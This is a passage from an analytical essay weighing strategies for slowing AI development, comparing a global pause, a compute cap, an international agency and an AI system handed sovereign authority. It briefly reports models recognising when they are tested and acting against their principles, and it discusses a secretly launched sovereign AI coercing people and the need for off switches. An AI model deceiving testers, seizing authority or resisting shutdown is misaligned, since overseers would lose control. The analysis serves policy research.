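A story about an AI-designed virus, a frightened public and an emergency summit can make a global pause seem more probable than the phrase "a global pause" does alone. Lifland mentions two detailed plans for an international slowdown, Plan A and Plan S. Detail makes such plans easier to criticise and carry out, but every added step lowers the chance that events will follow the plan exactly.

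Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake less often when asked for counts. In one problem, 65 per cent of people judged it more likely that a man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the mistake. A forecaster can imagine 100 versions of the next three years and count how many include a pause, then how many include a virus, a summit and a pause.

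### Choosing the comparison to suit the conclusion

An expert cited by CNA thought an AI slowdown could be harder to achieve than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, by how long they go without a crash. Both comparisons are reasonable, but for different proposals. Cold War treaties resemble a deal between rival powers, while airline safety resembles regulation of companies that already want to avoid accidents. An advocate who used the airlines' record to predict a US–China pause would make the pause look too easy, and a sceptic who used the failure of the Baruch Plan to predict the fate of domestic safety tests would make the tests look too hard.

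Such freedom of choice can distort results. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated researchers who analysed random data in several reasonable ways and reported whichever analysis produced a finding. The rate of false findings rose from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent. Forecasters can limit this freedom by writing down the reference class before looking up its success rate. They can also ask an opponent to choose a second class and then report both rates.

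### Testing one plan and trusting its rival

People often look for political obstacles to the plan they dislike and assume that the alternative will work. In January, Amodei listed the obstacles to slowing AI and then wrote that research on steering and understanding AI had "a good chance" of succeeding in time. In November he called a pause "infeasible" but said he believed it was "possible" to build AI safely. This holds the two plans to different standards, because a possible plan can still be less likely to succeed than one that people call infeasible.

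Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well instead of arguing for it. This is a fairer criticism of the opening of Amodei's November essay than of his January essay, where he described the technical methods at length and admitted that models can recognise when they are being tested. But his optimism in January depended partly on new laws, and he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even his modest proposals. His preferred plan therefore had its own political feasibility problem.

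Technical forecasts also need checking against events. Amodei said a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Anthropic's model Claude so that it almost never acted against the spirit of its written principles. In September, he reported that milder versions of the Hugging Face incident had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. "Almost never" is too vague to show whether Anthropic missed the goal, which is a reason to ask for numerical forecasts. Supporters of a pause can likewise hold their own strategy to a lower standard if they reject alignment research because nobody has shown it will succeed in time, then rely on a treaty that nobody has shown China would sign.

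In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. In a follow-up published in 1984, telling people to be fair did not help, but the bias disappeared when they asked themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. An analyst comparing AI plans can similarly ask whether encouraging progress by negotiators would be evidence that a treaty will arrive in time. If not, encouraging progress by researchers shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence that their work will.

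### Claims that help make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948, with the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will fail. A claim that a policy is infeasible can likewise become true if the people who would have to act believe it.

Leahy and Gabe, who favour a halt to AI progress, report hearing similar reasoning from AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people said that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but infeasible, so they argued in public for something milder in order to be taken seriously. An observer who counted them as opponents of a halt would have one more reason to think it infeasible. Sparkman and colleagues suspect that misjudging public opinion does similar harm to climate policy, because people who think they are in a minority talk less about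 the issue and feel more pressure to conform. Their survey couldn't test this.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of correcting a mistaken belief about other people's views among about 500 married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Among those told the true figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. That is a large effect for one piece of information, though signing up for a service is much easier than stopping an industry.

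Beliefs can create or worsen some political obstacles. If American officials expect China to cheat, they may race and bring about the outcome they feared. Beliefs don't affect technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of detecting a better training method with cameras. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to stop under a pause, so his claim that a pause is infeasible is partly a statement about what Anthropic will do. A prediction can also make its own outcome less likely, as Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have done by helping to win support for restraint.

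Forecasters can test how much pessimism itself lowers the chance of a pause by estimating that chance twice, first assuming that the main actors think a pause is hopeless and then assuming that they think it is achievable. If the chance rises only from 1 to 2 per cent, pessimism isn't the main obstacle.

### Weighing a speaker who has something to gain

If self-interest could explain either position on a pause, it is weak evidence against both. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient" for a company whose billions in revenue would continue while its competitors paused. Karpf points out that when Amodei later called for a slower pace, Anthropic was leading the AI race, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.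 But one could just as easily say that calling a pause infeasible is convenient for a company that sells AI.

It helps to assess a speaker's testimony separately from their argument. Suppose a listener thinks a plan is equally likely to fail or succeed. A disinterested expert would call it hopeless 90 per cent of the time if it were going to fail and 30 per cent of the time if it were going to succeed. Hearing this expert call it hopeless should raise the listener's estimate of failure to 75 per cent. A company that would lose money under the plan might call it hopeless 90 per cent of the time if it were going to fail and 80 per cent of the time if it were going to succeed, so its statement should raise the estimate only to 53 per cent.

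Listeners don't need to discount the company's reasons in the same way if others can check them. Whether China would keep training depends on China's incentives and on what inspectors could see, whoever raises the question. But self-interest affects which reasons a speaker mentions, so listeners should look for the ones left out. They should do the same with campaigners for a pause who depend on donations.

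Disclosing a financial interest helps readers, but less than one might expect. Holden Karnofsky began *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, by stating that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more when the guesses were high. Of these, the advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

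## How should feasibility be weighed against what a strategy would achieve?

A funder deciding whether to support a global pause needs to know more than that it has, say, a 1 per cent chance of happening. Funding an unlikely plan can be worthwhile if the money makes success noticeably more likely and success would matter enough, while funding a likely plan is a waste if the plan would have happened anyway.

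### A rule for choosing

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, writes that the real question is the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall chance of success. As a formula:

value of effort = Δp × B + Δq × S − Δh × H − C

Δp is how much the effort changes the chance of full success, and B is the benefit of full success. Δq and S are the same quantities for partial success, and Δh and H are the same quantities for an attempt that backfires. C is what the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere.

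Suppose two plans would each save a million lives if they succeeded. Raising one plan's chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent saves 10,000 lives on average, and so does raising the other's from 40 to 41 per cent. The starting chance doesn't affect the value of the effort, because the lives it accounts for would be saved on average without that effort.

A plan's current chance of success affects how hard it is to raise that chance by a percentage point. Going from 2 to 3 per cent multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, while going from 40 to 41 multiplies them by only 1.04. A campaign that improved either plan's odds by a tenth would add 0.2 percentage points to the unlikely plan's chance and 2.3 to the likelier one's. But few people work on plans that most experts have dismissed, so useful, inexpensive tasks may remain undone. Advocates of a bold plan therefore need to show what an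 extra grant would change. Large stakes can't replace that evidence, because when the potential benefit is enormous, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimated gain can determine whether the grant looks worthwhile, and nobody can measure changes that small.

### Comparing the four families

The table applies the rule to each family of strategies, using invented inputs and assuming that each family receives the same effort, say $100 million over five years. On the scale used here, the worst outcome of AI is 0, the best is 100, and the present course is 50. Each entry is a change in probability, in percentage points, multiplied by the resulting gain or loss, so the totals are in hundredths of a point on the scale.

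| Strategy | Full success | Partial success | Backfire | Total before C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause | 0.3 × 30 | 1.0 × 5 | 0.5 × 8 | 10 |
| Compute cap | 0.8 × 15 | 1.5 × 2 | 0.5 × 6 | 12 |
| International AI agency | 1.0 × 9 | 2.0 × 2 | 0.5 × 4 | 11 |
| Aligned sovereign system | 0.2 × 50 | None | 0.3 × 50 | −5 |

The figure of 0.3 for the pause would raise the earlier central estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. If the same money would be worth 8 in alignment research, the pause, the cap and the agency are all worth funding, but by small margins. Changing the inputs shows how much the order depends on them:

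| Change | Pause | Cap | Agency | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 11 | −5 |
| Effort adds 0.1 points to the pause's chance | 4 | 12 | 11 | −5 |
| Effort adds 0.6 points to the pause's chance | 19 | 12 | 11 | −5 |
| Partial success is worth nothing | 5 | 9 | 7 | −5 |
| Backfires are twice as likely | 6 | 9 | 9 | −20 |
| Better algorithms halve the benefit of a cap | 10 | 6 | 11 | −5 |
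| 80% of sovereign systems are aligned, not 40% | 10 | 12 | 11 | 15 |

The ranking of the pause, the cap and the agency isn't stable, so a funder shouldn't rely on it. The sovereign system comes last in every row except the final one, where it comes first. Its rank depends mostly on one technical number, the chance that a system which gains power is aligned. If an aligned system is worth 100 and a misaligned one 0, handing over authority is worthwhile only when that percentage chance exceeds the value of the present course. Someone who valued the present course at 80 would gain nothing by handing authority to a system that was 80 per cent likely to be aligned.

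A funder who can't tell which plan is best can divide the money among several, since the first few million dollars spent on a plan usually achieve more than the last few. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but rejects the view that people worried about AI should abandon alignment research and campaign only for a ban. He thinks that view would make more sense for someone highly confident that only a ban lasting decades would let humanity survive.

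### What delay costs

A pause also postpones the benefits of AI, which lowers B. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 argument by Bostrom that slowing down for more than a few years would generally be bad for people alive today. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, everyone who died during the delay would miss out. Even if the initial risk from AI were 99 per cent, the case for delay would depend on how fast it reduced that risk.

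Bostrom assumes that a person alive today has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly chance of a non-AI catastrophe that ruins humanity's future at 0.1 per cent. He concludes that, even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects a reduction of that size to be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

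At Carlsmith's death rate, about 7 per cent of people now alive would die during a ten-year pause, compared with 22 per cent at Bostrom's. A ten-year pause that cut the risk from AI by 10 percentage points would therefore pass the test with Carlsmith's figure but fail it with Bostrom's. For someone concerned mainly with future generations, the pause would need to cut the risk by only about 1 percentage point.

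### Who could authorise a sovereign system?

Neither a developer's board nor a national legislature has authority over everyone a sovereign system would govern. A treaty ratified by nearly every state would come closest to providing it. But because the handover could be permanent, the governments that signed the treaty would also be deciding for people not yet born.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests a more modest proposal, a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. Rost applies six tests, which cover legitimacy, accountability, whether people could correct the system or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. The proposal fails four of them. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the problems of scope and resilience. The other two failures are harder to fix, because citizens couldn't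 follow the system's reasons and would have no effective control over something so much more capable than they are. A sovereign system would do worse, since its mandate is open-ended by definition.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that being right about policy gives someone the right to rule. Joseph Raz offers a more favourable standard, on which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People would then need to judge only the system's record, but Rost doubts that they could. They could presumably see whether wars and diseases had become rarer, but not whether a better alternative existed or whether a slow harm was building up. Rost's own standard is demanding. A proposal must pass all six tests, and Rost concedes that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly.

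Legitimacy affects feasibility because people resist rulers they don't accept. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) considers a system legitimate if the people who live under it accept its authority as justified, and warns against assuming that they would accept a well-aligned system. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An AI with such a switch would not really be sovereign, because whoever held the switch would have the final say. A plan for a sovereign AI would therefore lack something most of these voters want.

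### Does it avoid the need for consent?

A developer that launched a sovereign system without asking permission would face far fewer vetoes at the start than a treaty does. But its board and staff would still have to cooperate, any of them could reveal the plan, and the host government could stop it. American officials blocked or delayed finished models in the summer of 2026, so a developer planning such a launch would probably have to hide it from its own government.

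More people could object after the launch. Soldiers, officials and engineers would have to follow the system's instructions, or it would have to coerce or replace them. Coercion would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the system shares human aims. If most people didn't want an AI to govern them, a system that shared their aims would have a reason to ask their permission first, so the plan would again depend on political support. Even if its designers replied that it should follow what people would want after careful reflection, somebody would have to choose how the system works that out, and people who disagreed with the choice would have a reason to resist.

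### Why rivals might use force

A rival government could see the launch as the permanent end of its independence. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might tempt states to go to war to secure the advantages of human-level AI or deny them to others. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

In a simple model, a government would suffer a loss L if a rival's AI system came to dominate it. The government puts the probability of this at d, and the probability that an attack would prevent it at s. Attacking looks worthwhile if s × d × L is greater than the expected loss from the conflict. With L at 100, s at 40 per cent and d at 50 per cent, the government would accept an expected loss of up to 20. If a successful demonstration raised d to 90 per cent, it would accept up to 36, so evidence that the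 rival's project works makes an attack more tempting. Against a nuclear-armed rival, covert sabotage is more likely than bombing.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", a strategy under which rivals would threaten to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluate the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. If the threat of sabotage works, no state can launch a sovereign system without the others' agreement. Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable because it depends on countries being unable to defend themselves against sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of attack.

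Proof of alignment might not reassure a rival either. Chinese leaders who accepted that an American system was aligned would still ask whose aims it served. Giving them a say in those aims would weaken their motive to attack, but the sovereign system would then depend on a negotiated agreement between the United States and China, much as a pause would.

### How the technical and political odds interact

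An open project would have more time for testing but would need governments to agree. A secret one could avoid asking them but would have fewer outside checks and less time. With invented figures:

| | Open project | Secret project |
|---|---|---|
| System is aligned | 60% | 20% |
| It gains power, if aligned | 2% | 30% |
| It gains power, if misaligned | 1% | 30% |
| Aligned system in power | 1.2% | 6% |
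| Misaligned system in power | 0.4% | 24% |

The secret project is five times as likely to put an aligned system in power but sixty times as likely to put a misaligned one there. An analyst might multiply the 60 per cent technical estimate from engineers planning careful work by the 30 per cent political estimate from strategists planning a quick launch. The result would be an 18 per cent chance of success, which is not the chance for either project. Anyone estimating the odds of a sovereign system should therefore choose a route first and base both estimates on it.

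The evidence needed to win consent can also increase the danger. Convincing foreign governments that a system is aligned may require showing them how it works, which could help them build their own. Revealing less would reduce that risk but give them less reason to trust the system.

### When half a strategy is worse than none

In a 1956 article, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. They called this the theory of the *second best*. For example, a polluting monopoly may limit its output to keep prices high. Without pollution controls, breaking it up would lower prices but might increase pollution enough to do more harm than the monopoly did.

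A pause that restrains only careful developers could fail in the same way. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, points out that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Suppose the careful labs have a 70 per cent chance of being first to build a dangerous system, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster if they are. The other labs have a 30 per cent chance of being first and a 40 per cent risk. The overall risk of disaster is 19 per cent. If only the careful labs pause, and their chance of being first falls to 35 per cent, the overall risk rises to 29.5 per cent. Even if they use the time to cut their own risk to 2 per cent, the overall risk is still about 27 per cent. But if they cut their own risk to 2 per cent and keep a 60 per cent chance of being first, the pause lowers the overall risk to about 17 per cent.

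How much ground a paused leader loses depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. With the compute needed for a given capability falling almost threefold a year, Carlsmith calculates that a holdout with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic research might slow during a pause because there would be fewer large experiments, or AI might speed it up.

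A short pause can also create a *compute overhang*. Chips keep improving while large training runs stop, so AI may advance in one jump when the pause ends. *Pause For Thought* argues that gradual progress is safer because researchers can find faults in weaker systems first. In the same debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would push less cautious researchers to countries not covered by it, and push labs operating legally to use loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

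Not every partial measure has these effects. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs by law would also slow Chinese labs, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese labs now gain from American work.

An international AI agency might also end up able to stop training runs but not approve any. To approve a run, a regulator may need to see a company's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country, but the United States would expect Chinese staff at an international agency to pass on what they saw. Sharing all the secrets would solve this but erase the leader's advantage. Merging the projects would concentrate power over AI, which is the main way Carlsmith worries restraint could do more harm than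 good.

### Building the brakes first

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Carlsmith calls preparing this option "building the brakes". Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reports on a small group of engineers working on technology to make this possible.

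The option to act later is valuable when better evidence may arrive before the decision. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that continuing at full speed is very dangerous. Slowing down gains 30 units of value if it is and loses 5 if it isn't, and building the tools for slowing down uses up 1. The expected value of slowing down now is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 1. The expected value of building the tools, waiting for perfect evidence, and slowing down only if the danger is real is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5.

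The advantage disappears if the warnings are poor. If evidence reveals only a third of the dangerous cases in time and gives a false alarm in a tenth of the safe ones, waiting is worth 0.6, less than slowing down immediately. The calculation also assumes that governments would use the brakes when warned. Building better tools adds little if nobody has the authority to use them, so it is important to settle who decides. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts are considering this question for an emergency stop.

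A staged agreement can create such options, but each stage should leave the world better off even if the next never comes. Sharing counts of AI chips would do that, but a long American halt that begins before China has agreed to anything may not. Lifland and colleagues' earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but they now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation. Carlsmith favours safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability over a single pause, because a pause may end before anyone has solved the problem.

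A country can also keep its options open without preparing to slow down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become more resilient and avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Such preparation would still have some value if every agreement failed.

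### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Campaigning for a pause could also change the chances of a compute cap. The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its *radical flank*, might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The group either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Violent tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group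 from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but its demands made no significant difference.

A call for a global pause is a radical demand, not a radical tactic, so these results give little evidence that it makes a cap look either moderate or extreme. Radical demands did reduce support for the group making them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the moderates may have looked better by contrast because participants read about the two groups in quick succession.

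Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 it surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London. Support for a more moderate group, Friends of the Earth, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, but their support for climate policies showed no similar rise. A UN climate summit took place at the same time and may have caused some of the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

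*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger experiment, with 8,001 French people. Reading about disruptive or destructive protests instead reduced support for climate policies as well as for the protesters, and moderate groups did not benefit. Together, the studies give AI campaigners little reason to expect disruptive protest to help pass a law, even where it helps a moderate organisation.

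The evidence on AI itself is more about campaign messages than demands. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Of the AI harms that participants read about, human extinction made them least willing to act. This is evidence against leading with extinction, but not against demanding a pause, since campaigners can give other reasons for one.

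The decision rule should also count a strategy's effects on other plans. In the earlier example, a compute cap was worth 15 if it succeeded. If campaigning for a pause raised the cap's probability of success by 0.2, the campaign's value would rise from 10 to 13, ahead of both the cap and the agency. If it lowered that probability by 0.2, the campaign's value would fall to 7, and the money would do more good in alignment research.
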